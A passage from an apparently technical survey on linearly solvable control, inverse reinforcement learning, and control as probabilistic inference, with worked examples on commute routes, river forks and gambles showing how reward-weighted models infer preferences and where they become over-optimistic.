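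The first term is linear in v, and the second is a positively weighted sum of log-sum-exp functions, which are convex, so L is convex in v. It is not convex in z, and Dvijotham and Todorov found that minimising over z was slower and could get stuck in local minima. The derivative of L with respect to v(s′) is the recorded number of arrivals in s′ minus the number expected under the model given the recorded departures. At the minimum the two numbers are equal, much as demonstrated and expected features match in MaxEnt IRL.

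But here the expectations look only one step ahead, so the algorithm never has to solve the control problem. Once it has v, the state costs follow from the linear Bellman equation:

c(s) = v(s) + log Σ p(s′ | s) exp(−v(s′)).

A second algorithm, OptQ, adjusts c instead. Its likelihood is also convex, but evaluating it requires solving for z after every change to c. MaxEnt IRL requires the same repeated computation, and Dvijotham and Todorov describe it as a special case of OptQ (subject to the condition on successors above). OptV and OptQ give the same answer when every state has its own parameter, but they generally differ when v and c are linear combinations of features, because a linear combination for v does not correspond to one for c.

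Dvijotham and Todorov also say that the policy determines the costs and values uniquely, whereas an ordinary MDP allows a continuum of them. This is roughly right, but there are exceptions. Adding a constant to every v leaves the policy unchanged and alters only the costs of the states where trips end. We can also compare two states directly from a record only if some third state can lead to either of them. Suppose A leads only to C, B leads only to D, and no other state leads to C or D. We can then learn from the record how A compares with B overall, but not how the cost of going through A divides between A and C.

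The formula for c also assumes that the agent cares only about expected cost. Dvijotham and Todorov's *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* extends LMDPs to agents who seek or avoid risk by replacing the KL divergence with a family of related divergences. The optimal policy is still proportional to p(s′ | s) exp(−v(s′)), so an observer infers the same v from the same behavior, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. But the state costs that produce this v depend on that attitude, so the observer has to know it to recover them.

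### What the passive dynamics change

Suppose a river forks, and a drifting boat enters the left channel nine times in ten. An observer records a piloted boat that takes each channel half the time. The optimal policy satisfies

u*(left) / u*(right) = (0.9 / 0.1) × z(left) / z(right),

and the left-hand side is 1, so z(right) must be nine times z(left). The expected remaining cost is therefore log 9 ≈ 2.2 lower on the right. The pilot pays a control cost of 0.51 at the fork to turn 0.9 and 0.1 into even odds. An observer who assumed uniform passive dynamics would infer a gap of zero and conclude that the pilot didn't care.

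| Piloted boat goes left | Gap, true passive dynamics | Gap, uniform passive dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 0 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 2.2 |

The gap here is v(left) − v(right), so a positive number means the right channel is better. In the first row, the second observer mistakes drifting for a preference. The observers also make different predictions about a fork in still water, where a drifting boat is equally likely to go either way. If each channel there leads somewhere as good as before, an even split at the original fork would lead the first observer to expect the boat to go right 90% of the time, and the second to expect 50%.

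These gaps are in units of the control cost. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines LMDPs with a weight λ on the KL divergence, which makes the optimal policy proportional to p(s′ | s) exp(−v(s′)/λ). The inferred gap is then λ log 9, so an observer who doesn't know λ can infer only the ratios between gaps from the record.

Wrong passive dynamics can also make it impossible to fit the behaviour. For example, in a ring-shaped channel where the current carries boats clockwise nine times in ten, a drifting boat arrives at and leaves every position equally often. The same is true of a boat that goes anticlockwise, and OptV's likelihood depends only on those counts. Given the drifting boat's path and the true passive dynamics, OptV correctly infers that all positions are equally good. It infers the same values if the passive dynamics are assumed to be uniform, but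 then it predicts that the boat will go each way half the time. No assignment of costs to positions can do better, because predicting mostly clockwise movement would require each position to be better than the one before it, all the way around the ring.

A reward for moves could fix this. If clockwise moves earn log 9 more than anticlockwise ones, uniform passive dynamics reproduce the drift exactly. In general, q(τ) exp(R(τ)) = exp(R(τ) + log q(τ)), so a sufficiently flexible reward can absorb any passive dynamics. An observer who fits such a reward describes the boat well in this channel, but would wrongly predict that it goes clockwise in still water too. The observer cannot distinguish what the agent wants from what would have happened anyway using behaviour alone, and has to get the passive dynamics from somewhere else, for example from physics or from watching the system run without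 an agent.

### Comparisons with earlier algorithms

Dvijotham and Todorov tested OptV against the algorithms of Ng and Russell, Abbeel and Ng, and Syed and colleagues. In the first test, an expert crossed a grid with obstacles. The task was an ordinary MDP, so OptV's model of the expert was wrong. Each action moved the expert to the intended neighbouring cell with probability 0.9 and otherwise to another neighbour at random. All the algorithms received the expert's exact visit frequencies, as if the record were infinitely long.

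OptV was the fastest at every grid size. It inferred a value function close to the true one, while Ng and Russell's heuristic gave a quite different one. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and Syed and colleagues' recovered the expert's policy exactly. OptV's policy was not exact, but its cost was only 6% above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% above it on a grid of size 40. MaxEnt IRL produced the same result as OptV but took about 20 times as long. The discount factor was 0.5, so a cost ten steps away counted about a thousandth as much as an immediate one, and the test provides little evidence about long-range planning.

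The second test was to swing a pendulum upright, and this time the expert did solve an LMDP. OptV recovered the optimal policy almost exactly, with an average cost of 13.06, against 41.15 for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and 57.21 for Syed and colleagues'. OptV also had the advantage that the other two algorithms had to choose from a coarse list of actions, with only ten for Abbeel and Ng's.

The third test used a realistic amount of data, 12,000 transitions of a pendulum that had to keep moving at a constant speed in either direction. With a separate value for each state, OptV now did quite poorly. A version with ten adjustable bell-shaped features recovered the values fairly accurately, but fitting the features is not a convex problem and needs a good starting point. All three experts were simulated. The tests show mainly that OptV saves computation when someone already knows the passive dynamics.

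In their survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) agree that avoiding repeated solutions of the control problem is an advantage. They object that values can be harder to approximate than rewards, and that a value function learned under one set of dynamics may not work under another. The second objection is less serious because OptV also yields the state costs, which can be used to solve a new control problem, although any error in v carries over to them. On the first objection, Dvijotham and Todorov argue that other algorithms also need features for values, since they have to solve the control problem in every round.

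### Continuous time and path integrals

Physical systems move continuously. Consider an object on a line, with position x, that drifts at speed a(x) while random noise of strength σ jostles it. The agent can add a push u, at a cost of u²/(2σ²) per unit of time, on top of the state cost c(x). Writing v′ and v″ for the first and second derivatives of v, the Bellman equation becomes

0 = min over u of { c(x) + u²/(2σ²) + (a(x) + u) v′ + (σ²/2) v″ }.

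The best push is u = −σ²v′, which leaves a squared term, −(σ²/2)(v′)². Substituting v = −log z turns the noise term (σ²/2)v″ into −(σ²/2) z″/z + (σ²/2)(z′/z)², and the last part cancels the squared term. The result is again linear:

c(x) z = a(x) z′ + (σ²/2) z″.

Fleming and Mitter first applied this substitution to control. According to Dvijotham and Todorov's 2012 chapter, it then remained a mathematical curiosity for over 30 years. In 2005 Kappen generalised it and noted that the solution is a path integral, an average over random paths. If many copies of the object drift from x without any push, z(x) is the average of exp(−total state cost) over their paths. One can therefore estimate z by simulating the uncontrolled system instead of solving the equation.

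The quadratic cost equals the KL divergence. Over a short time h, the noise spreads the object's position into a bell curve with variance hσ², and the push shifts the centre of the curve by hu. The divergence between the shifted and unshifted curves is (hu)²/(2hσ²), or hu²/(2σ²), which is the cost of the push over that time. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for whole paths, the divergence between the controlled and passive distributions equals the expected total control cost, and the optimal value is the logarithm of the partition function.

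With several dimensions, the cancellation requires noise and control to act in the same directions. Pushing in a direction without noise would produce movements that never occur passively, so the divergence would be infinite. If noise acts in a direction where the agent cannot push, a squared term remains and the equation is no longer linear. The control cost must also be lower in directions with more noise, which is an odd requirement for a machine, since an engine doesn't burn less fuel on a windy day. Rescaling the state cost can absorb an overall factor between noise and control cost, but the noise fixes the relative control costs of different directions. *Neural Navigation Functions for Zero-Shot Generalizable Motion Planning* (2026) uses a single learned matrix for both the noise and the control cost, and describes the link as a structural choice.

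### Can an agent choose transition probabilities?

An LMDP agent can choose any distribution over the possible next states if it accepts a penalty, but real agents usually cannot. In the commute where police close the exit one morning in ten, the LMDP driver who tries to leave the highway accepts a penalty of 0.03 to raise the chance of a closed exit from 10% to 18%, because staying on the highway has the higher reward. The previous section found the same distortion in the general MaxEnt formula. The LMDP shows that it arises because the formula describes an agent who can change the probabilities of the environment's random outcomes in exchange for a penalty.

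Dvijotham and Todorov anticipated the complaint in 2010, replying that ordinary MDPs are no more natural as models of a physical world with continuous actions and passive dynamics. They added that an LMDP can approximate an ordinary MDP, with passive dynamics and state costs chosen so that each original action has the same cost in both problems. The LMDP agent also has options that the original agent lacks, so its optimal cost is never higher.

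Todorov's 2014 lecture slides show the approximation working well on a machine-repair problem, where the LMDP policy's cost was 1% above the optimum and a random policy's was 64% above. The approximation is not guaranteed to work as well on other problems. For inverse problems, it also requires known action costs and as many actions as there are possible next states.

In a deterministic environment the objection mostly disappears. If each action leads to a different next state, an agent that randomises its actions chooses the next-state probabilities. The objection also disappears in continuous time when noise and control act in the same directions. The agent can then only shift the Gaussian distribution over next states, but Dvijotham and Todorov's 2012 chapter reports that being able to reshape it would not change the optimal policy in the limit of short time steps.

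Systems that move in discrete steps through a continuous space fall between these cases. Ito and Kashima (2022), in *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces*, point out that the assumption fails even for a linear system with Gaussian noise, because the control input can't change the variance of the next state. They prove that, for systems where noise adds to the control input, an agent could achieve the optimal LMDP transitions if it knew the noise before choosing its input, which isn't possible in practice.

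Ito and Kashima use a reference system that receives random inputs instead of none. The next state is a deterministic function f(s, a) of the state and the input. If g(a) is the probability density of the random inputs, the optimal policy is proportional to g(a) z(f(s, a)). The agent now chooses only the distribution of its inputs, which it can control, and the Bellman equation for z is still linear. Ito and Kashima add that the inverse problem is still convex. For a linear system with quadratic costs, the policy is the standard optimal controller plus Gaussian noise. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, with 21 possible forces, the method kept the pole near upright.

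This makes the theory realistic by having all the randomness come from the agent rather than the environment. It doesn't help with the police and the exit. In *Dynamical System Optimization*, Todorov (2025) is also cautious about how far LMDPs reach. He shows that one can match an LMDP with an MDP that has a deterministic policy by building the MDP's cost to fit. For standard MDPs with random policies, he writes that an equivalence "does not seem possible in general".

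Other recent work separates what the agent controls from what it doesn't. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) treats the policy and the transition probabilities as two separate choices, each with its own KL penalty. Changing the transition probabilities then represents optimism or pessimism about how the system will evolve, rather than control over it. On that reading, the LMDP driver at the exit is optimistic. *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* (2026) considers agents that can choose only from a restricted set of policies. The best policy in that set is the one whose trajectory distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the reward-weighted distribution.

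## Control as probabilistic inference

The reward-weighted trajectory distribution has already appeared twice, as the distribution closest to q that matches some averages and as the behaviour of an optimal LMDP agent. It also follows from Bayes' rule if rewards set the probabilities of some imaginary observations. Later papers usually start from the derivation in Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018).

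### Optimality variables

Levine adds a yes-or-no variable Oₜ, called an optimality variable, to each step of a trajectory. Its probability depends on the reward:

p(Oₜ = yes | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)).

A step with a reward of zero always gets a yes, and a step with a reward of −0.69 gets one half the time. The answers are independent once the states and actions are fixed, so the probability that every step of τ gets a yes is the product of these terms, exp(R(τ)). Let q(τ) be the probability of τ before anyone has seen the answers. If they all turn out to be yes, Bayes' rule gives

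p(τ | all yes) = q(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where Z = Σ_τ q(τ) exp(R(τ)) is the probability that all the answers are yes.

In the commute example, suppose a driver who tosses a coin at each junction makes 1,000 trips. As before, the reward is zero for each highway mile and −0.35 for each local mile. About 250 trips follow the highway all the way, and all of them get a yes at every step. Another 250 take the mixed route, and half of those get a yes at every step, as do a quarter of the 500 trips on local streets. The total with a yes at every step is 250 + 125 + 125 = 500 trips, so Z is 1/2. Of these 500 trips, 1/2 take the highway and 1/4 take each of the other routes. The LMDP driver chooses the routes with the same probabilities.

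The exponential has the advantage that multiplying the probabilities adds up the rewards, though Levine admits that it may look arbitrary at first. Other choices are possible. For example, *Follow the Winners* (2026) weights each trajectory by a polynomial based on its rank within a sampled set.

### Backward messages and soft values

Listing every trajectory is impractical, but the posterior probability of each action can be calculated backwards from the end. Let β(s, a) be the probability that all answers from now on are yes if the agent takes action a in state s, and let β(s) be the same probability before the agent has chosen. Then

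β(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) Σ p(s′ | s, a) β(s′),

β(s) = Σ p(a | s) β(s, a),

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. These quantities are called backward messages, and p(a | s) is the action prior, the probability of each action before the evidence comes in. By Bayes' rule,

p(a | s, all yes) = p(a | s) β(s, a) / β(s).

The answers from earlier steps make no difference, because they say nothing about the action once the current state is known.

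Levine assumes a uniform action prior and drops it from the equations. Define Q(s, a) = log β(s, a) and V(s) = log β(s). In a deterministic environment,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′) and V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

These are the Bellman equations of ordinary control, except that V would then be the largest Q. The logarithm of the sum lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus log n, where n is the number of actions, so V is called a soft value. (In a random environment the first equation becomes over-optimistic, which the next section deals with.)

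In the commute example, staying on the highway at the exit has a message of 1 and leaving has a message of 1/2, so the exit's message is their sum, 3/2. Entering the highway has a reward of 0, so it also has a message of 3/2. Taking local streets has a message of 1/4, so the message at home is 3/2 + 1/4 = 7/4.

| Choice | Reward | Message | Q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit: stay on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
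| Exit: leave | −0.69 | 1/2 | −0.69 | 1/3 |
| Home: highway | 0 | 3/2 | 0.41 | 6/7 |
| Home: local streets | −1.39 | 1/4 | −1.39 | 1/7 |

The routes have probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, as in MaxEnt IRL. The best route from the exit has a return of zero, but the exit's soft value is 0.41 because this driver maximises expected return plus the entropy of the choices, and the driver still has a choice there. A driver who used ordinary values in the same exponential formula would enter the highway with probability 4/5 instead of 6/7. This second action model appears in the Pittsburgh study, and Levine discusses it under the name Boltzmann exploration.

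Messages of 3/2 and 7/4 can't be probabilities because they exceed 1. Restoring the coin-toss prior gives 3/4 at the exit and 1/2 at home, which match the desirabilities z in the LMDP. Levine notes that dropping a uniform prior loses no generality, because the reward can absorb any prior. In the commute, absorbing the prior takes the same log 2 adjustment at each junction as in the comparison with LMDPs.

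### Temperature

A temperature α changes the probability of a yes to exp(r/α). The agent then maximises expected return plus α times the entropy of its choices. In the commute, with the action prior left out, this gives:

| Temperature | Highway | Mixed | Local | Soft value at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 32% | 23% | 1.58 |
| 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% | 0.56 |
| 1/2 | 76% | 19% | 5% | 0.14 |
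| 1/4 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.02 |

The soft value here is α log Z, where the factor α restores the units of reward. As α approaches zero, the soft value approaches the ordinary optimal value, and the driver always takes the best route or, if several tie, divides the trips among them. Levine describes a four-legged robot rewarded only for speed. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to run in some arbitrary direction, but under the maximum-entropy policy it runs in all directions equally often, which makes that policy a good starting point for learning more specific tasks.

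For linear systems with quadratic costs, a positive temperature adds noise around the best action, and the average action of the soft policy is exactly the optimal one. Levine points out that this is not true in general.

The temperature α adds no flexibility to the model, because dividing every reward by α has the same effect. An observer therefore can't infer α from behaviour alone, and the same is true of the weight λ on an LMDP's control cost.

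### Positive rewards and discounting

If a reward r is positive, exp(r) exceeds 1 and cannot be a probability. Levine suggests subtracting the largest possible reward from every step and says that the result is exactly equivalent. This is true when all trajectories have the same number of steps, but not in the commute, where subtracting c from every step lowers the return of the highway route by 2c and that of the local route by only c.

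An undirected model avoids the problem because its factors need not be probabilities. It attaches a non-negative factor exp(r(s, a)) to each step and normalises once at the end. Ziebart used this version in 2010 as a conditional random field, a standard model for labelling sequences. The calculations are the same, but Z is no longer a probability. The earlier fit to seven commutes needs this version because it gave highway miles a positive reward of 0.16.

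Discounting can also be included in the model by letting the process end after each step with probability 1 − γ, after which the agent receives no reward. Expected future rewards then shrink by a factor of γ per step. Levine says that this change is trivial to make throughout, but it makes a deterministic environment random, and conditioning on yes then distorts the transition probabilities. For example, with γ = 0.9 and a certain cost of 10 at the next step, ordinary discounting gives a value of −9. The backward message is 0.9 exp(−10) + 0.1, whose logarithm is about −2.3, because if all the answers were yes, the process almost certainly ended before the cost was incurred. The correction for random transitions in the next section restores the value of −9.

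### Planning and learning in one model

Planning uses this model with a known reward to infer the trajectory, by computing p(τ | all yes). Inverse reinforcement learning uses it to infer an unknown reward from known trajectories. Levine treats each demonstration as a sequence for which all the answers were yes, and learns the probabilities of those answers.

The quantity to maximise is

log p(τ | all yes) = log q(τ) + R(τ) − log Z,

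which is the log-likelihood of MaxEnt IRL. The last term is essential. Without it, an observer would maximise the probability that the demonstrated trajectory gets only yes answers. Setting every reward to zero would achieve this perfectly, because every trajectory would then get only yes answers. Subtracting log Z, the log probability of the evidence, penalises a reward for making the other trajectories look good too.

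The same term, log Z, solves the planning problem. In a deterministic environment, it is the optimal value, as for the LMDP, and its gradient gives the expected features needed for learning. A later section explains how to compute them efficiently.

### Where the idea came from

In 1960 Rudolf Kalman noticed that the equations for controlling a linear system with quadratic costs match those for estimating its hidden state from noisy measurements. Researchers struggled to extend this duality to other systems, and *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (Todorov, 2008) explained why. Kalman's duality matches the dynamics of one problem with the transpose of the dynamics of the other, but a nonlinear function has no transpose. It also matches the curvature of the cost-to-go v with the covariance of the estimate, when the curvature should match the inverse covariance if exp(−v)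 is to be a probability density. Todorov removed both obstacles by rewriting the estimator in terms of the inverse covariance.

Todorov then proved that LMDPs correspond to hidden Markov models with yes-or-no measurements. A particular measurement has probability exp(−c) in a state with cost c, and the desirability z is proportional to the probability of all the remaining measurements. These measurements are Levine's optimality variables, in a model that has states but no separate actions. The correspondence holds only for control problems whose control cost is a KL divergence.

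Others had treated planning as inference. Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated actions as hidden variables and conditioned on reaching a goal within a fixed number of steps. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that the number of steps was arbitrary and that the resulting plan did not maximise expected reward. They rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and used them as probabilities without exponentiating them. In their model, the process ends at time T with probability (1 − γ)γᵀ, and a reward can arrive only at the end. The probability of receiving it is then 1 − γ times the expected discounted return, so maximising this likelihood solves the ordinary control problem, even when transitions are random.

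Toussaint and Storkey used expectation-maximisation, which alternates between inferring hidden variables and improving the policy. With exact inference, this is essentially policy iteration, a standard method from the 1960s. On a 100 × 100 maze, it needed less computation than the standard methods, mainly because it was given the starting point and could ignore irrelevant states. Toussaint and Storkey cautioned against overstating this result.

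Inference has a clearer benefit when the state has many parts. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) wrote the whole control cost as one KL divergence, which let them use existing approximate inference methods. One of their tasks was to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time to a neighbouring position. With only four blocks, six positions and 11 steps, exact inference needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. Belief propagation, a fast approximation, worked reliably with four positions but usually failed to converge with more. A slower generalisation of it found a correct plan in every test with a fixed goal.

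### What "optimality" means

Oₜ depends only on the immediate reward, so Oₜ = yes does not mean that the agent made the best choice at step t, despite the variable's name. A step with zero reward always gives Oₜ = yes, even if it leads towards a disaster. A step with a large negative reward usually gives Oₜ = no, even if it is the only one available. In the commute example, the highway is certainly the best route, but its posterior probability is 4/7. This is how often a driver of this kind is predicted to take the highway, not anyone's confidence that the highway is best.

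The distinction matters most for agents that are still learning about their environment. Such an agent is uncertain which action is optimal, so each action has some probability of being optimal. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows that the posterior from optimality variables can be far from this probability.

The counterexample is a single choice among N actions, repeated many times. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 always gives 2 or always gives −2, and the agent initially considers both equally likely. Every other action gives slightly less than 1. The agent should try action 2 once, because one trial reveals which reward it gives. This lowers its total reward by 1.5 on average compared with knowing the answer from the start.

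Action 2 has an expected reward of zero, so an agent that exponentiates expected rewards gives it a weight of exp(0) and gives each other action a weight of about exp(1). With 100 actions, the agent chooses action 2 about once in 270 tries, and lowering the temperature makes that choice rarer. Its total loss, or regret, grows in proportion to N even at the best temperature. Thompson sampling, an older method that draws one possible environment from the agent's beliefs and acts optimally for it, has an average regret of 2 for any N.

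The remedy is to exponentiate before averaging over what the agent doesn't know. Action 2 then has a weight of (exp(2/α) + exp(−2/α))/2, which exceeds exp(1/α) when the temperature α is below about 1.64.

| Temperature | Chance of action 2, expected reward | Chance of action 2, averaged exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 1/3 | 0.05% | 9% |
| 1/10 | 0.00005% | 99% |

These figures are for 100 actions, before the agent has tried any. In larger problems, the same idea leads to K-learning, an algorithm that adds a bonus proportional to 1/n to the estimated reward of an action the agent has tried n times. O'Donoghue and colleagues report that K-learning's regret is at most 2.2 on the problem above. In a grid where the only large reward required moving right at every step, K-learning and Thompson sampling performed well as the grid grew, while the usual method's learning time grew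 exponentially.

This remedy works only if the agent distinguishes what it doesn't know from what is random. If action 2 gave a reward of 2 or −2 at random each time, the agent would learn nothing useful by trying it, but averaging the exponentials would still lead the agent to favour it.

Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, give a proper definition of optimality as an event: a state and action are optimal at a given step if the optimal policy would reach that state at that step and take that action. They illustrate this with a chain of L states that ends in a reward of 1 or −1, with equal probability. Each move gives a small negative reward, and the agent can leave at any point without penalty. Leaving is optimal with probability 1/2 in every state, so an agent that chooses separately in each state with these probabilities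 needs around 2ᴸ attempts to reach the end. But going partway and then leaving is never optimal. The first move is optimal only if the final reward is 1, so an agent that conditions on its earlier actions being optimal will continue to the end once it has made that move. It needs two attempts on average. Computing the probabilities of optimality exactly is usually intractable, so the paper's algorithm, VAPOR, approximates them by solving a convex optimisation problem.

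None of this affects the reward-weighted distribution as a model of how an agent behaves when it knows its environment, as taxi drivers mostly know their city. It does matter when the agent is still learning. If a newcomer takes an unfamiliar road to find out where it goes, an observer using the standard model would infer that the newcomer likes that road. O'Donoghue and colleagues also acknowledge that algorithms based on optimality variables perform very well where exploration is easy.

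### Inferring a policy instead of a trajectory

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) uses no optimality variables. It gives each deterministic policy π a probability proportional to exp(J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected return. Because the expectation is inside the exponential, rare high returns no longer have an outsized influence. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives a reward of 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The second action has a probability of 85% under the optimality-variable model and 38% under Tolpin's.

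In a deterministic environment where no state repeats, the two approaches give the same probabilities if the trajectory model has a uniform action prior. The commute has four deterministic policies, because even a policy that takes local streets specifies what to do at the exit. Their weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The last two policies both follow the local streets, so the three routes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The driver has to choose one policy per trip and keep to it, like the agent in the chain.

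Policy inference and maximising return plus entropy can give different policies when an agent can revisit a state, as another of Tolpin's examples shows. One action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The other gives no reward and returns to the same state with probability ρ, or else ends the episode. Policy inference gives the second action a probability of 27% whatever ρ is. An agent that maximises return plus entropy also chooses it 27% of the time when ρ is 0, but 78% of the time when ρ is 0.9, because each return brings another choice and more entropy. Tolpin's comparison exaggerates the gap by leaving out the action prior. If the agent is penalised for KL divergence from a uniform prior over the two actions, instead of rewarded for entropy, the 78% falls to 46%.

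The better model for inferring rewards depends on whether people settle on a policy or choose afresh each time. Tolpin's model better fits someone who decides once to avoid local streets, and the trajectory model someone who hesitates at every junction. Policy inference is harder to compute because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so Tolpin approximates the distribution with weighted samples.

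### Active inference

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, also treats action as inference but represents goals differently. According to *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020), the main difference is how the two frameworks encode value. Control as inference adds optimality variables to the agent's model of the world and leaves that model accurate, whereas active inference puts preferences into the model itself, as a prior belief that the agent will observe what it wants. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) draws the same contrast between encoding goals through priors and through conditioning. The 2020 paper also finds that active inference is equivalent to KL control, the family of problems that includes LMDPs, when the agent can fully observe the state.

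The theories differ more when information is incomplete. An active-inference agent minimises its expected free energy. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) writes this quantity as risk plus ambiguity minus novelty. Risk is the KL divergence of the states the agent expects from those it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the state, and novelty is the amount it expects to learn about how its environment works. One of the paper's tests uses a maze with a reward in one of two arms and a cue elsewhere that reveals which arm. Ambiguity and novelty can give the agent a reason other than the reward to visit the cue.

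Nuijten and colleagues derive this objective from ordinary variational inference by adding what they call epistemic priors. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) uses similar priors and concludes that they fully realise planning as inference. But these priors work more like an extra reward for information. They depend on the posterior the agent is computing, so they are not beliefs it holds beforehand.

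An ordinary reward-maximising agent will visit the cue without that extra reward if it can adapt its later actions to what it learns, because the visit raises its expected return. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) argues that expected free energy approximates this optimal behaviour. An agent committed to a fixed sequence of actions gains nothing from the cue unless it gets a reward for looking.

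Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) proved in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* that active inference and control as inference can both have regret that grows linearly with the number of episodes when the agent chooses actions by the exponential rule. Even without that rule's randomness, active inference's information term shrinks too quickly to guide exploration reliably. After n trials it is of order 1/n, while the error in the agent's estimates is of order 1/√n, so the agent can give up on the best action too soon. Taking the square root of the information gain fixes this. With a fixed reward, the corrected agent still has no better guarantee than one that explores according to the uncertainty in its value estimates. It does have an advantage when an adversary chooses new rewards after seeing the agent's data, because the information gain doesn't depend on the reward.

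## Random transitions and causal entropy

Conditioning on a yes at every step changes the probability of everything that could have affected the answers. That includes the agent's actions, but also the environment's responses to them. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action that pays 0 and a gamble that pays 2 or −4 at even odds, so that gambling loses 1 on average. Leaving out the action prior, the reward-weighted distribution is:

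| Trajectory | q | exp(R) | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21.3% |
| Gamble and win | 1/2 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 78.5% |
| Gamble and lose | 1/2 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.2% |

The products add up to Z ≈ 4.70. Under this model, the agent gambles 79% of the time and wins 99.8% of its gambles. No policy could achieve this win rate, because half of all gambles lose whatever the agent does.

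In general, Bayes' rule gives the transition probabilities

p(s′ | s, a, all yes) = p(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)) / Σ p(s″ | s, a) exp(V(s″)),

where V is the soft value, the logarithm of the backward message. Levine interprets this as an agent that controls the environment as well as its own actions, but pays a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. Here the agent pays a KL penalty of 0.68 to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 99.8%. Its expected payoff rises from −1 to 1.99, so the gamble is worth 1.31 after the penalty. That would make sense for an LMDP agent, but a gambler can't buy luck.

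The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this optimism bias and illustrates it by conditioning on winning the lottery. In the reward-weighted model, a one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth 20 has a weight of about 485, while not buying a ticket has a weight of 1.

### Two averages over next states

The optimism comes from how the model averages over next states. Exact inference gives

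Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))],

whereas ordinary control uses

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)].

These are equal if all possible next states have the same value. Otherwise the first is larger, by about half the variance of V(s′) when the spread is small. In the commute where police close the exit one morning in ten, the difference is only 0.03, and switching to the ordinary average lowers the probability of trying to leave the highway from 30.6% to 30.0%.

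For the gamble, the two averages are 1.31 and −1. With the ordinary average, gambling has a weight of exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 and playing safe has a weight of 1, so the corrected agent gambles 27% of the time. Tolpin's policy inference gives the same answer, as it does for any one-step choice.

Lowering the temperature makes the reward-weighted model worse:

| Temperature | Gambles, reward-weighted | Gambles, corrected |
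|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 48% |
| 2 | 59% | 38% |
| 1 | 79% | 27% |
| 1/2 | 96% | 12% |

At a low temperature, the corrected model gives near-optimal behaviour, as it should. In the reward-weighted model, as the temperature falls, the value of an action instead approaches the value of its best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is.

Other kinds of inference don't necessarily avoid the problem. For example, the single most probable trajectory in the first table is to gamble and win. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, compare several kinds and find the earlier ones adequate only in environments with little randomness. Their own version finds the policy with the highest (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)], where λ is a risk parameter. This is still risk-seeking when λ is positive, and at λ = 1 it would always gamble here. It maximises expected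 reward only as λ approaches zero.

The error can also arise without exponentials. Some methods learn from recorded trajectories which actions preceded a given return, and then act as if a high return were going to follow. If the recorded agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to play safe or gamble, every return of 2 would have come from a gamble. A policy conditioned on a return of 2 would therefore always gamble, and its average return would be −1. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows that such methods fail in a simple gambling environment even with infinite data, and recommends conditioning on quantities that don't depend on luck, such as the expected return.

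### What the wrong model infers

An observer who assumes that the agent can buy luck will misread its preferences. Suppose the observer has an unlimited record of the corrected agent, and knows that playing safe pays 0 and losing pays −4, but not that winning pays 2. The agent gambles 27% of the time and wins half of those gambles, so 13.4% of the record consists of wins. Fitting the reward-weighted model by maximum likelihood means matching that frequency:

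(exp(w)/2) / (1 + exp(w)/2 + exp(−4)/2) = 0.134.

The solution is w = −1.16. The fitted model predicts that the agent gambles 14% of the time, although the observer saw it gamble 27% of the time. The model gets the wins right but gives losses a probability of only 0.8%.

The observer could improve the fit by ignoring the outcomes and fitting only the choices, which gives w = −0.33. Alternatively, the observer could treat the losing payoff as unknown too. Both payoffs then come out at −1, the gamble's true average, and the model fits the entire record perfectly. But it implies that the agent doesn't care whether it wins. The cost of these errors becomes clear if the chance of winning rises to 90%:

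| Model | Winning payoff | Gambles at even odds | Gambles at 90% odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected model | 2 | 27% | 80% |
| Reward-weighted, choices and outcomes | −1.16 | 14% | 22% |
| Reward-weighted, choices only | −0.33 | 27% | 39% |
| Reward-weighted, both payoffs unknown | −1 | 27% | 27% |

The corrected model's predictions are also what the agent really does.

### Holding the transitions fixed

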